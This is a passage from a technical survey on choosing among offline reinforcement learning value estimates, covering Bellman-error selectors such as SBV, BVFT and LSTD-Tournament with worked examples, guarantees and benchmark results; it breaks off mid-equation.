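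Their setting differs slightly from estimator selection. Each candidate is an estimate of the optimal Q-function, which gives the expected discounted reward for taking an action and then acting as well as possible. The Bellman equation for this function uses the best next action instead of the target policy's next action. Each candidate implies a policy of taking the action with the highest estimated value, and the goal is to pick a candidate whose policy earns a high reward.

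Their method, Supervised Bellman Validation (SBV), works as follows:

1. Split the logged episodes at random, with 80% for training and 20% for validation.
2. Train the candidate Q-functions on the training episodes.
3. For each candidate, compute the target r + γ max Q(s′, a′) for every training transition. Then fit an ordinary regression that predicts this target from the state and action.
4. On the validation episodes, average the squared difference between the candidate and its fitted regression. Choose the candidate with the lowest average.

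Regression with squared loss estimates the average target, which is what the Bellman error requires. When no state recurs, the regression combines data from similar states. In the running example, the targets for the true Q-function at A are 9 and 0, equally often. The regression learns their average, 4.5, which matches the true Q-function's value at A, so the score is 0.

SBV also addresses the circularity problem. Its regression targets don't change during fitting, so the analyst can choose the regression's settings by prediction error on the validation episodes, as in any supervised problem. This is an advantage over FQE, whose targets change in every round.

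Zitovsky and colleagues state when the score should work. The log must give every state and action a probability of at least some ψ > 0, the regression must be accurate, and at least one candidate must have a low Bellman error. If the estimated root mean squared Bellman error is at most e and the estimate is off by at most d, then the root mean squared value error is at most

(e + d) / (√ψ (1 − γ))

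This bound can be very loose. For the rival in the running example, e is about 2.06 (the square root of 4.25), d is 0 if we know the Bellman errors exactly, ψ is 1/4 and γ is 0.9. The bound is therefore about 41, while the actual root mean squared value error is 2.06.

A small simulated problem with four states shows why at least one candidate needs a low Bellman error. Among the candidates with high Bellman errors, the best-scoring one's policy earned 0.185, although another's earned 0.953. Once the comparison included candidates with low Bellman errors, the best-scoring policies were all close to optimal. Selection by squared TD error got rapidly worse in more random versions of the environment, while SBV's performance remained stable.

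The same pattern held in two larger simulations, and only SBV did well in both. In a bicycle-balancing task with little randomness, squared TD error did well, but importance sampling estimated a value of zero for almost every policy. In a mobile-health problem with a lot of randomness and only 30 episodes of 25 steps, importance sampling did much better and squared TD error much worse.

FQE's results depended on its settings. On the bicycle task, the three policies it ranked highest had an average standardized value of 0.239 with one setting and 0.878 with another. On the mobile-health problem, the same averages were 0 and 0.984. In three of these four runs, the policy FQE ranked first came from its own training algorithm with its own settings. The worry about validating an estimator with another of the same kind therefore has some empirical support.

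#### The Atari results

The largest test used 12 datasets from four Atari games. Each dataset had 10 million transitions for training and 2.5 million for validation. For each one, the researchers trained a smaller and a larger network with the DQN algorithm and saved each network at 50 points during training, which gave 100 candidates. The table shows the average reward earned by the five policies each selector ranked highest, scaled so that 0% means it picked the five worst policies and 100% means it picked the five best.

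| Selector | Pong | Breakout | Asterix | Seaquest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBV | 95% | 81% | 69% | 65% |
| Squared TD error | 87% | 64% | 60% | 47% |
| Importance sampling | 66% | 37% | 43% | 24% |
| FQE | 98% | 41% | 53% | 34% |

SBV was clearly best on three games and slightly behind FQE on Pong. The FQE results come from one dataset per game, because running it took a lot of computation, while the other methods' results are averages over three datasets. FQE usually ranked the smaller networks above the larger ones, although the larger networks produced the best policies in Breakout, Asterix and Seaquest.

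SBV also required a lot of computation. It took almost a week per Atari dataset on six A100 GPUs, compared with under ten minutes on the smaller problems. When Zitovsky and colleagues removed the larger networks from the comparison, the remaining ones all had large Bellman errors, and SBV chose policies much worse than the best available.

### How far the two studies conflict

The two papers' mathematical results are compatible. Both prove that the value error is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the Bellman error, and both say that this guarantee fails when relevant states and actions are missing from the logged data. SBV fixes the double sampling problem, which the MuJoCo experiments had avoided by using a deterministic simulator. In that simulator, a perfect SBV regression would only reproduce Bellman errors that the analyst can already compute exactly, so SBV would still have ranked residual minimization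 above FQE on HalfCheetah.

The experiments disagree mainly because their candidates and logs differed. In the Atari tests, all the candidates came from DQN, which holds its targets fixed for a while as FQE does, and none came from residual minimization. The dataset was also large and varied, and the researchers had found a network whose Bellman error became low. In the MuJoCo tests, the log contained none of the target policy's exact actions, and one candidate had been trained to minimize the score.

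Zitovsky and colleagues also measured success differently, by the reward that the chosen policies earned. This matters for estimator selection because a high reward doesn't show that the chosen values are accurate. They suggest using SBV to tune FQE and expect Bellman error to be more informative there, since FQE is meant to estimate values accurately, but they did not test this. For a fixed target policy, the direct evidence comes from Fujimoto and colleagues, and most of it is unfavorable to Bellman error.

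A very low Bellman error is therefore much more informative than one that is only lower than another candidate's. Suppose an analyst with γ = 0.99 can tolerate an average value error of 5. The bound guarantees this if the average absolute Bellman error is below 0.05 on the states and actions that the target policy visits. If the largest occupancy ratio is 10, the average on the log has to be below 0.005 to give the same guarantee. A candidate that meets this standard is accurate enough regardless of how the others score. But if one candidate scores 2 and another scores 3, the analyst learns very little about which is more accurate.

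### What other repairs assume

Several other methods remove the variance term. They differ in which candidates they can choose between, what they assume beyond coverage, and what the analyst must still decide.

| Method | Chooses between | Assumes | Analyst supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| BErMin | Q-functions | A valid bound on the regression's error | The regression and the bound |
| ModBE | Nested function classes | One class can represent every regression target | A formula for the training algorithm's estimation error |
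| Regret minimization | Settings of FQE | One setting gives nearly perfect regressions | Nothing |
| Kernel loss minimization | Settings of FQE | The same, by a more lenient measure | A kernel |
| Duality-based estimation | Q-functions | One candidate has a low Bellman error, and one class of test functions can detect errors | The classes of test functions |
| IBES | Q-functions | One candidate has a low Bellman error | Regression models for validation to choose from |

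**BErMin** dates from 2011 and, like SBV, estimates the average target by regression. It then adds an upper bound on the regression's own error, so that a candidate isn't selected because of a lucky fit. With this addition, the selected candidate's Bellman error is within a constant factor of the lowest available, plus a term that shrinks as the log grows. The user has to supply the bound, and Zitovsky and colleagues say that calculating a tight one is often impractical. They also note that nobody had evaluated BErMin empirically. BErMin also needs separate data for training the candidates and fitting the regressions. When they tried such a split on Seaquest, the regressions became less accurate because the benefit of independent data did not make up for having half as much.

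Two methods use the fact that the variance term cancels when different functions predict the same targets. Suppose the targets at A are 9 and 0, equally often. A prediction of 4.5 has a mean squared error of 20.25, and a prediction of 3 has 22.5. The targets' variance contributes 20.25 to both errors, so the difference of 2.25 is the squared distance between 3 and the correct average of 4.5.

**ModBE** uses Bellman error to choose among function classes, such as networks of increasing size. Lee, Tucker and colleagues designed it for algorithms that learn a policy by repeated regression (*Oracle Inequalities for Model Selection in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). ModBE trains with the smallest class and keeps the regression targets from that run. It then fits each larger class to the same targets and compares the errors on held-out data. If a larger class does better by more than a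 set tolerance, ModBE rejects the current class and repeats the process with the next one.

Under these restrictions, ModBE guarantees that the chosen policy is, up to constant and logarithmic factors, as good as if the analyst had known from the start the smallest class that can represent all its own regression targets. The classes must be nested, meaning that each contains the one before, and Lee and colleagues explain that the guarantee is impossible otherwise. ModBE therefore can't choose between a neural network and a decision tree, or between FQE and a simulator. The tolerance depends on a formula for the training algorithm's estimation error, which has been derived for simple cases. In experiments, ModBE matched the best class on a single-decision problem and on CartPole, a pole-balancing task, but not on MountainCar.

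**Regret minimization**, from Miyaguchi's 2022 paper, applies the same cancellation to FQE's settings. Each setting defines a regression procedure that turns one Q-function into the next. In every round, the method compares a procedure's error with the lowest error any candidate achieves on the same targets. The best candidate replaces the unknown true average, and the analyst has nothing to tune.

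The weak point is the reliance on that best candidate, because comparing the procedures can't reveal a mistake they all make. The guarantee is also based on a procedure's worst performance over all possible Q-functions, including ones FQE would never produce, so the bound may be large even if the procedure does well in practice. The bound's statistical error shrinks with the fourth root of the amount of data, so halving it takes 16 times as much data. Computation grows with the square of the number of candidates.

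The same paper's **kernel loss minimization** multiplies the TD errors of pairs of transitions and gives more weight to pairs with similar states and actions. Different transitions have independent noise, so this resembles sampling twice from nearly the same state. The kernel defines "similar", and the best choice depends on quantities the analyst doesn't know. Miyaguchi tested both methods on a simulated inventory problem with 480 transitions from a random policy. The candidates were boosted decision tree models with 1 to 128 trees. Regret minimization did better than kernel loss minimization with most of the six kernels tried, especially over long horizons and when the target policy was far from random.

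**Duality-based residual estimation** is a newer method from *Duality-based Residual Estimation for Fully Offline Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (Miyaguchi, 2026). It multiplies the TD error by a critic, which is a test function of the state and action, and averages the product over the log. Because the TD error isn't squared, its noise averages out. The average is zero for the true Q-function whatever the critic, while some critic gives a nonzero average for any false one. After an adjustment for the critic's size, the largest average equals the root mean squared Bellman error. In the running example, the critic that gives the largest adjusted average for the rival is proportional to the rival's Bellman errors, and it recovers the square root of 4.25.

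The method searches a class of functions for the best critic by minimizing a loss on the data, so validation can choose among several classes. Its statistical error shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, so halving the error takes four times as much data. If none of the classes contains a good critic, a bias remains no matter how much data there is. The published experiment is a proof of concept on FrozenLake, a small grid world, where the selected Q-function stayed close to the best candidate for three target policies. The method estimates the same Bellman error as SBV, but more efficiently, so cancellation and missing transitions affect both methods in the same way.

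**IBES** (Identifiable Bellman Error Selection), from *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?*, uses regression to predict the TD error directly, rather than the whole target as SBV does. The target may be a complicated function, but for a nearly correct candidate the average TD error is close to zero everywhere, so even a small network can learn it. In the running example, the true Q-function's TD errors at A are 4.5 and −4.5, and the regression learns their average, 0.

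For each candidate, IBES fits networks of several sizes and keeps the one that predicts best on held-out data. On CartPole, on the similar task Acrobot and on randomized versions of both, IBES needed less data than SBV to select equally well. Choosing the network size by validation mattered, because in the randomized versions IBES selected poorly with a network fixed at 32 hidden units, even with a lot of data.

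One objection to IBES applies only to policy selection. Suppose one candidate is 100 times the optimal Q-function and another is the optimal Q-function plus some noise. The first candidate implies the optimal policy, but IBES rejects it because its Bellman error is large. Rejecting it is a mistake if the aim is to find a good policy, but correct if the aim is to estimate a value accurately.

IBES did much worse on Atari than on the small control problems. The researchers drew a million transitions each from Breakout and Seaquest, two of the games on which SBV had done well. They used half to train candidates with a different algorithm and half for selection. Neither IBES nor FQE consistently beat random choice, even though a randomly chosen policy fell short of the best one by, on average, 40% to 70% of the gap between the best and worst policies. A two-stage method, in which FQE chose ten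 candidates and IBES picked one of them, had been reliable on the small problems but was no more consistent on Atari.

In Breakout, when all the candidates came from early in training, IBES tended to pick the ones that had trained least. This is probably because none of the candidates was close to correct, and the least trained had small values everywhere. Small values produce small Bellman errors wherever the rewards are also small, so a candidate that has learned almost nothing can get a good score.

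## Comparing value functions in pairs: the batch value-function tournament

Most repairs for the double sampling problem require the analyst to choose a regression, a kernel or a class of critics. *Batch Value-function Approximation with Only Realizability* (Xie and Jiang, 2021) avoids that choice by using the candidate value functions themselves. Its selector, the batch value-function tournament (BVFT), takes two candidates at a time, uses their values to sort the logged transitions into groups, and averages within each group. This lets the analyst estimate a related quantity, the projected Bellman error, from the log instead of estimating each candidate's Bellman error.

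In 2019, Chen and Jiang conjectured that good coverage and realizability, meaning that the true Q-function is among the candidates, are not enough alone to learn from a reasonable amount of data. BVFT assumes only realizability about the candidates, but it requires a stricter kind of coverage than the one in the conjecture.

### Grouping states by their values

Suppose one of two candidates is the true Q-function, but the analyst doesn't know which. Two state-action pairs go in the same group if each candidate gives them equal values, even if the two candidates disagree on what that value is. The true value is then constant within each group, whichever candidate is true.

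The tournament then averages the targets r + γQ(s′, a′) over all the transitions in each group. For the true Q-function, the expected target at any state-action pair is the true value of that pair. This value is the same throughout a group, so the true Q-function matches its group averages apart from sampling noise, however much the grouped states differ in other ways. Because a group can contain thousands of transitions, the noise averages out even if no state recurs.

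A false candidate can't match its averages in every group. Xie and Jiang show that using group averages amounts to using the Bellman equation of a simplified environment, where the agent jumps to a random logged state-action pair from its current group before each step. This equation has only one solution, for the same reason the ordinary Bellman equation does, and that solution is the true Q-function.

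The selector works as follows:

1. Sort each candidate's values into bins, for example 0 to 1, 1 to 2 and so on.
2. For each two candidates, put state-action pairs in the same group if they share a bin under both candidates.
3. Average one candidate's targets within each group.
4. Take the difference between that candidate's own values and the group averages, and compute the root mean square over the log.
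5. Repeat this with every other candidate as the partner, and keep the largest result as the candidate's score. Select the candidate with the lowest score.

Xie and Jiang designed the method for the optimal Q-function, so their targets use the best next action. The version for estimating a policy's value uses the target policy's next action. Zhang and Jiang developed this version in *Towards Hyperparameter-free Policy Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* and call it BVFT-PE.

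The tournament compares candidates in pairs because grouping by all of them at once could produce too many groups. With 10 bins per candidate, two candidates produce at most 100 groups, but ten could produce 10 billion, and hardly any group would contain more than one transition. The maximum number of groups doesn't depend on the number of states, since the groups come from the candidates' values.

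In the running example, the true Q-function gives states A, B and C the values 4.5, 10 and 0, and the rival gives them 3, 7.5 and 2.5. If the bins are narrow enough, each state has its own group, and the projected Bellman error equals the ordinary Bellman error. The true Q-function scores 0 and the rival scores 2.06 (the square root of 4.25), so BVFT picks the right candidate.

With only two bins, 0 to 5 and 5 to 10, A and C share a group because both candidates give them values below 5. For both candidates, the targets average 4.5 at A and 0 at C. A has twice as many transitions as C, so the group average is 3. This is 1.5 below the true value at A and 3 above the true value at C, which gives the true Q-function a score of 1.84. The rival's value equals the group average at A and is 0.5 too low at C and 2.5 too low at B, so it wins with a score of 1.27.

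### Comparisons between two false candidates

The argument for grouping assumed that one of the two candidates is true. But in a tournament with ten candidates, 36 of the 45 comparisons are between two false ones, and the scores from those comparisons can be meaningless.

We can add two false candidates to the running example. One gives 4.29 to A and C and 10 to B, and the other gives 2 to A and C and 8 to B. Because each candidate gives A and C the same value, BVFT puts A and C in one group when it compares the two, however narrow the bins are. The first candidate's targets average 6.43 at A and 0 at C. With twice as much data at A as at C, the group average is 4.29, which matches the candidate's value. Its value at B is correct, so it gets a perfect score of 0.

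But the tournament also compares this candidate with the true Q-function, which gives A and C different values and so puts them in separate groups. The candidate scores 2.62 in that comparison, and only its worst score counts, so the 0 doesn't help it. The true Q-function scores 0 in all its comparisons if the bins are narrow and the log is large. A misleading comparison between false candidates therefore can't make a false candidate win.

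This protection depends on at least one candidate being close to the truth. If all the candidates are poor, no comparison reliably exposes their errors.

### Choosing the width of the bins

Bins can also be too narrow. Suppose the log records A's features so precisely that no two visits look identical, and each candidate gives slightly different values to different visits, such as 4.499 and 4.501. With extremely narrow bins, every transition is alone in its group, so the "average" target is that transition's own target, and the score is the square root of the mean squared TD error. Zhang and Jiang prove this for any log in which a candidate never gives the same value twice.

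The width of the bins changes the result in the running example as follows:

| Bins | Groups | True Q-function | False rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely narrow | One per transition | 3.18 | 2.60 |
| Narrow | A; B; C | 0 | 2.06 |
| Two bins | A and C; B | 1.84 | 1.27 |
| One bin | A, B and C | 3.54 | 2.17 |

The rival wins at three of the four widths. Xie and Jiang's theory gives a width, but that width depends on unknown properties of the environment and the data, and Zhang and Jiang found it too small to be practical.

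Zhang and Jiang solve this by computing each candidate's score at several bin widths and keeping the lowest. In the example, this gives 0 for the true Q-function and 1.27 for the rival, so the rule picks the true Q-function. The rule is plausible because narrow bins leave noise in the averages and wide bins merge states whose values differ, and both errors tend to raise the score. When they plotted the score against bin width for ten candidates on the control problem Acrobot, all ten curves were U-shaped.

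The rule also scores a false candidate at the bin width most favorable to it. With a single bin, a candidate that gives 4.55 to all three states in the running example has an average target of 4.55, so it scores 0 and ties with the true Q-function. Zhang and Jiang point out this weakness and suggest penalizing wide bins, but they left the penalty out because they never saw the problem in practice.

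BVFT therefore has almost no settings. The analyst must still decide which widths to try, but this is a much smaller choice than designing a neural network for FQE.

### How much data the guarantee requires

Zhang and Jiang prove a guarantee for BVFT-PE. Let L be the number of candidates, δ the allowed probability of failure and C a measure of coverage. If the log contains on the order of

C² ln(L/δ) / (ε⁴(1 − γ)⁴)

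transitions, then with probability at least 1 − δ the selected candidate's root mean squared value error is at most

ε · V + (2 + 4√C) · b / (1 − γ)

V is the largest possible policy value, and b is the best candidate's largest error at any state and action. The bound holds on the states and actions that the target policy visits, as well as on those in the log.

The required data grows slowly with the number of candidates. With δ = 0.05, going from 10 candidates to 1,000 less than doubles it. Halving ε, however, takes 16 times as much data. Halving a statistical error usually takes four times as much, and the other factor of four arises because halving the width of the bins can quadruple the number of groups. LSTD-Tournament, a later selector that uses the candidates as critics, avoids this second factor.

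The other part of the bound is loose. In the running example, C is 2 and γ is 0.9, so the multiplier on b is about 77. If the best candidate is off by as much as 0.1, the guarantee allows the selected one to be off by 7.7. This is more than the policy value itself, so the bound is useful mainly when one candidate is almost exactly right.

### Why the coverage assumption is so strong

C is the product of two numbers. One requires every action to have a reasonable probability in every logged state. The other limits the ratio

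P(s′ | s, a) / μ(s′)

where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving to s′ after taking action a in state s, and μ(s′) is the share of the log that starts in s′. The limit applies to every state and action, including those that the target policy never reaches. In the running example, A leads to B with probability 1/2 and B makes up 1/4 of the log, so the ratio is 2.

This is very demanding in a large environment. If transitions are deterministic, P(s′ | s, a) is 1 for whichever state comes next, so every state that can come next must make up at least 1/C of the log. An environment with a million such states therefore needs a C of at least a million. Xie and Jiang describe large environments where C can still be small. If each transition first picks one of d hidden factors at random, and the factor alone determines the probabilities of the next state, there is a log for which C is at most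 d times the number of actions.

The ordinary occupancy ratio compares the log with the target policy's behavior in the real environment. But BVFT's errors spread through the simplified environment, where the agent can jump between states in the same group and so might reach states that the target policy would never reach. The strict assumption guarantees enough coverage for any grouping.

Xie and Jiang give an example of what can go wrong under the ordinary condition. The agent starts in a state with two actions, whose true values are 1 and 1.9. The log includes a state that no policy can reach from the start, but omits the state that follows it. The unreachable state's true value is also 1. A false candidate gives the omitted state a value of 10, although its true value is 0. Under this candidate, the unreachable state's target is 10, while the target for the action worth 1 is still 1.

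The candidate and the true Q-function each give the action and the unreachable state equal values, so the two share a group. The log has twice as much data on the unreachable state as on the action, so the average target is (1 + 2 × 10)/3 = 7. The candidate's value for both is also 7, so it scores 0. An analyst might then report a value of 7 for a policy worth 1.

Deleting the data on the unreachable state would fix the problem, so in one sense the log covers too much. Xie and Jiang show that the same example can make FQE-style regression and residual minimization fail if they use these groups.

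The strict assumption isn't necessary when the log comes from running the target policy until the distribution of states has settled, because the analysis then works with C = 1 for any grouping. For other cases, Xie and Jiang suggest two precautions. The analyst can search for very different functions that all match their group averages, since a wide spread among them is a sign that the log doesn't determine the answer. Or the analyst can shift the bin edges until even the smallest group contains plenty of data, which removes the need for the coverage assumption, though such a grouping may not exist for every pair of candidates.

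### Could a better method do with weaker coverage?

Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues proved Chen and Jiang's conjecture later in 2021, in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Their proof uses two candidates. Xie and Jiang had predicted that any proof could use either just two candidates or a class of functions that are constant on fixed groups, because BVFT would extend any success in those cases to all others.

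It works by hiding the right answer among a very large number of intermediate states. An action at the start leads to one of the intermediate states, but only some of them are reachable, and the analyst doesn't know which. The log samples all of them equally. Each intermediate state leads to X, Y or Z. X is worth 1 and Y is worth 0, while the log never shows what Z is worth. Ignoring discounting, two possible environments are:

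| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of intermediate states that are reachable | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| A reachable state leads to X with probability | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| An unreachable state leads to Z with probability | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Value of Z | 1/3 | 1 |
| Value of every intermediate state | 1/4 | 1/2 |

In the remaining cases, an intermediate state leads to Y. Taking the action is worth twice as much in environment 2 as in environment 1, but in both environments 1/8 of the logged transitions from intermediate states lead to X, 3/8 lead to Z, and 1/2 lead to Y.

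BVFT puts all the intermediate states in one group. The candidate that is right for environment 1 has an average target of 1/8 + 3/8 × 1/3 = 1/4, which matches its value. The other candidate's average target is 1/8 + 3/8 × 1 = 1/2, which also matches its value. Both candidates score 0 whichever environment produced the log.

A cleverer method could tell the environments apart only by observing the same intermediate state several times. Foster and colleagues prove that the number of transitions any method needs grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of states, even though the ordinary coverage ratio in their example never exceeds 16. Xie and Jiang's stricter condition excludes the example because unreachable states often lead to Z, which the log doesn't cover. Foster and colleagues conclude that the condition can't be relaxed much, and they note that the theorem extends to estimating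 a policy's value.

One objection is that a real log wouldn't contain states that no policy can reach. Foster and colleagues prove a second theorem for logs that policies could have produced, but those logs may still contain states from selected time steps only. They left open whether complete episodes from a single behavior policy would be enough.

In *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues (2024) show that having the true Q-function among the candidates and a bounded occupancy ratio isn't enough to make accurate estimation practical. Their construction has two actions and two candidates, one of which is the true Q-function. The largest occupancy ratio grows only as the cube of the episode length H, but in the worst case the number of episodes needed to estimate the policy's value accurately grows exponentially with H.

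Their example shows how grouping states can turn good coverage into bad coverage. At each step the agent is in one of three states, and the candidates assign the same values to states 1 and 2. In the real environment, the target policy is in state 3 from the third step on, and state 3 makes up at least half the log at every step. But if we merge states 1 and 2, the log makes it look as if the target policy usually stays in the merged group. For H = 20, its apparent probability of still being there at the last step is at least 2.7%, while the behavior policy's probability of being there is less than one in a million. The estimate therefore depends on a group that the log hardly covers at that step.

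Complete episodes could help by showing which states follow one another over several steps. Jia and colleagues remove this advantage by inserting many extra steps in which one of the actions replaces the current state with a random draw from the log's distribution. After enough of these steps, the later part of an episode contains almost no information about the earlier part.

The same paper offers a partial defense of BVFT. If no state recurs in the log and every candidate assigns two states the same values, the analyst has no basis for treating those states differently, so merging them is the best available option. Jia and colleagues show, with upper and lower bounds, that coverage in the merged environment determines the problem's worst-case difficulty. BVFT's sensitivity to coverage therefore comes from the problem itself, as long as the analyst assumes only that one candidate is right.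 Avoiding this sensitivity requires further assumptions, such as that a known class of functions contains the occupancy ratio, and these usually add settings to choose.

### The 2021 experiments

The lower bounds concern the worst case. Zhang and Jiang tested BVFT on ordinary benchmarks, starting with five Atari games. They trained candidates with BCQ, an algorithm for learning from logged data, using various network sizes, learning rates and training lengths. In each of several hundred runs, they drew 10 or 15 candidates at random and ranked them, usually with 50,000 logged transitions.

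FQE and BVFT chose about equally good policies when FQE had a million transitions. BVFT did almost as well with about a twentieth of that amount, while FQE got much worse as the data shrank. Zhang and Jiang had no offline way to choose FQE's network, so they used the architecture that had produced the best policy in one of the games, Asterix. Better settings for FQE might have reduced the gap.

BVFT also beat squared TD error almost everywhere, usually by a wide margin. This included CartPole and Pendulum, whose transitions are deterministic, so BVFT's advantage there can't come from solving the double sampling problem. The result fits the MuJoCo evidence that even an exact Bellman error can be a poor guide, although Zhang and Jiang had expected squared TD error to do well.

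On Taxi, a grid world small enough for exact calculation, BVFT was competitive with a selector that used each candidate's exact distance from the optimal Q-function, and sometimes did better. It could do better only because the test measured the quality of the chosen policies. No selector can beat that one at finding the most accurate value function, so these results are weaker evidence for estimator selection than they look.

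The automatic choice of bin width did nearly as well as the best fixed width chosen in hindsight. Another simple rule, picking the candidate with the highest average value, worked well on Pong and Pendulum but failed badly on Seaquest and Acrobot.

#### Failure and repair on MuJoCo

No variant of BVFT consistently beat a random ranking on three MuJoCo tasks with continuous actions (HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2D). The training algorithms in these tasks produce a policy and a Q-function together, and the policy often settles long before the Q-function is accurate. The candidates included no good Q-function, so BVFT lacked the comparison it needs to identify the bad ones.

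Zhang and Jiang therefore discarded the Q-functions learned in training and used FQE to fit new ones. BVFT-PE then ranked the policies well, but so did FQE's own estimates, so most of the improvement came from FQE. Using FQE also brought back the problem of choosing its settings.

They next ran FQE with several settings for each policy and used BVFT-PE to choose among the resulting Q-functions. Ranking the policies by the chosen estimates worked about as well as the best single FQE setting, or better. From each Q-function, BVFT-PE used only two numbers per logged transition, the value at the current state and action and the value one step later. It had no information about which setting had produced which Q-function.

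Zhang and Jiang also measured how accurately the chosen Q-functions estimated each policy's value, which directly tests estimator selection. In all three tasks, the settings BVFT-PE chose gave more accurate estimates than the best fixed setting, because the best setting varied from policy to policy.

This is encouraging evidence that a selector with almost no settings can tune an estimator with many. But the MuJoCo simulator is deterministic, so the test provides little evidence about how the method handles the random transitions that motivated BVFT. BVFT-PE used only 50,000 transitions, but the FQE runs used a million, so the combined method loses the data advantage that BVFT had on Atari. Computation may also become a problem, since the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of candidates. Zhang and Jiang suggest eliminating weak candidates in smaller groups first, but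 did not test whether this affects the result.

#### Later results on Hopper

Liu and colleagues included BVFT in their 2025 tests on versions of Hopper with random noise in the transitions. Its results mostly matched those of squared TD error, as expected from Zhang and Jiang's analysis when the bins are too narrow to group anything. Liu and colleagues think the log of 3,200 transitions was probably too small for meaningful groups. With 57 bins per candidate, two candidates define 3,249 possible groups, which is more than the number of transitions. Wider bins would put more data in each group but would also merge states with different values, which is how the false rival won with two bins in the running example.

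## Tournaments that use the candidates as test functions

BVFT avoids double sampling by averaging over groups of transitions, but its result depends on the bins that define the groups. Two newer tournaments do without bins by using the candidates as critics, the test functions that a selector multiplies by TD errors. A candidate's score is the largest of a few averages of these products over the log.

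### Why a fixed critic avoids double sampling

As in duality-based residual estimation, multiplying the TD error δ by a critic f adds no variance term to the average. For a given state and action, f(s, a) is a fixed number, so

E[f(s, a) · δ] = E[f(s, a) · ε(s, a)]

where ε is the Bellman error. Squaring the TD error amounts to using δ as its own critic. That critic depends on the random next state too, so the noise multiplies itself and can't cancel.

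In the running example, the true Q-function's TD errors at A are −4.5 and 4.5, equally often. Multiplying them by a critic that equals 2 at A gives −9 and 9, which average to zero.

The true Q-function scores zero with any critic, apart from sampling noise, but it is hard to find a critic that gives every false candidate a score above zero. The simplest critic is 1 everywhere, which averages the TD errors. Suppose a candidate gives 4 to A and 10 to both B and C. Its Bellman error is −5 at A, 0 at B and 10 at C. Since A has twice as many transitions as C, the average is zero and the candidate passes. A critic that is 1 at C and 0 elsewhere would detect the error, with an average of 2.5, but in a large problem the analyst doesn't know where the errors are. A larger, more flexible set of critics is less likely to miss them, but it can fit the noise and is harder to search. The choice of set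 also becomes another setting to validate.

The critic also has to be independent of the noise in the TD errors, so the candidates should come from separate data. Liu and colleagues describe a subtler version of this problem. They estimated each candidate's values by averaging simulated episodes, so when a candidate served as its own critic, the same random episodes entered both factors and biased the product. To avoid this, they split the episodes into two sets and used one for each factor.

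### LSTD-Tournament

Liu and colleagues presented LSTD-Tournament at NeurIPS 2025. It builds on least-squares temporal-difference Q-learning (LSTDQ), which fits a Q-function as a weighted sum of given features.

Suppose there are two candidates, Q₁ and Q₂, and one of them is true. If we use the candidates as features, the true Q-function must have the form θ₁Q₁ + θ₂Q₂, with weights of either (1, 0) or (0, 1). LSTDQ finds the weights by multiplying the Bellman equation by each feature in turn and averaging over the log, which gives two equations for two unknowns. With the true Q-function as Q₁ and the false rival as Q₂, the running example gives

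25θ₁ + 15.375θ₂ = 25

18.75θ₁ + 13.375θ₂ = 18.75

LSTDQ would normally solve these equations. Here only two answers are possible, so we can just check each one. The weights (1, 0) satisfy both equations. The weights (0, 1) miss by 9.625 and 5.375. These gaps are the sizes of two averages: the rival's TD error times the true Q-function, and the rival's TD error times the rival itself. The larger one comes from

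½ × 4.5 × (−1.5) + ¼ × 10 × (−2.5) + ¼ × 0 × 2.5 = −9.625

With more than two candidates, LSTD-Tournament keeps each candidate's worst comparison, as BVFT does. This simplifies to

score(Qᵢ) = maxₖ |E[Qₖ(s, a) · δᵢ]|

where δᵢ is the TD error of candidate i and k runs over all the candidates. In practice an average over the log replaces the expectation, and the lowest score wins. In the running example, the true Q-function scores 0 and the rival scores 9.625.

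#### The guarantee and its matrix condition

Liu and colleagues prove that if one of m candidates is the true Q-function, then with n logged transitions and probability at least 1 − p, the selected candidate's policy value is within

(24V³ / σ) · √(ln(8m/p) / n)

of the truth. V is the largest possible value. Each pair of candidates has a 2 × 2 matrix made of the coefficients in its two equations, and σ is the smallest singular value of that matrix for the least favorable pair that includes the true Q-function. If σ is close to zero, the two equations barely determine the weights.

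The error shrinks as 1/√n, so reaching an error of ε takes on the order of 1/ε² samples, compared with 1/ε⁴ for BVFT. The two methods assume different coverage conditions, so neither guarantee is better in every case.

The bound is very loose. In the running example, σ is 1.24 and no value exceeds 10, yet guaranteeing an error below 1 with 95% probability would take about two billion transitions. In practice, a hundred transitions would almost always be enough to tell the true Q-function from its rival, because the true Q-function would typically score about 1 and the rival about 10.

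The guarantee also becomes much weaker when candidates are nearly alike. If we move the rival 99% of the way toward the true Q-function, the two features become almost identical and σ falls from 1.24 to about 0.00009. This makes the bound more than 13,000 times weaker, even though picking the wrong candidate would now change the policy value by only 0.015. Near-copies are common in tuning, since two FQE runs with slightly different learning rates can produce almost the same Q-function.

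The score doesn't require solving the equations, so it can be computed even when σ is tiny, but nearly identical candidates can still lead to a wrong choice. *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments* gives an example with a discount factor of zero and 200 candidates of the form 10,000F + tG, where F and G are unrelated features of the state and t ranges from −1 to 1. The true candidate has t = 0. The shared term 10,000F dominates every critic but provides no information about t. With 4,096 transitions, the noise in the true candidate's score is about 31, while the part of any candidate's score that depends on t is at most 2. The difference between two candidates would be a much better critic, because the shared term cancels.

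In Liu and colleagues' main experiments, the critics for each candidate were the candidate itself and its differences from the others, each divided by its standard deviation over the log. They gave no guarantee for this version, and it can fail when the standard deviation is estimated poorly. The 2026 paper constructs a problem in which one candidate has a root mean squared error of 0.00005 and the other has 1.1. With 100 logged transitions, the normalized version picks the worse candidate about 99% of the time. The better candidate's values vary mostly in rare states that the log usually misses, so the estimated standard deviation is far too small, and dividing by it inflates that candidate's score.

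### Pairwise Bellman validation

In October 2026, Lars van der Laan, Vasilis Syrgkanis and Nathan Kallus introduced pairwise Bellman validation (PBV) in the same paper. PBV also uses differences between candidates as critics, but for a different reason.

#### The ideal critic

Suppose we knew a candidate's value error Δ, its distance from the true Q-function at each state and action. Using Δ as the critic gives

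E[Δ · δ] = E[Δ²] − γE[Δ · Δ′]

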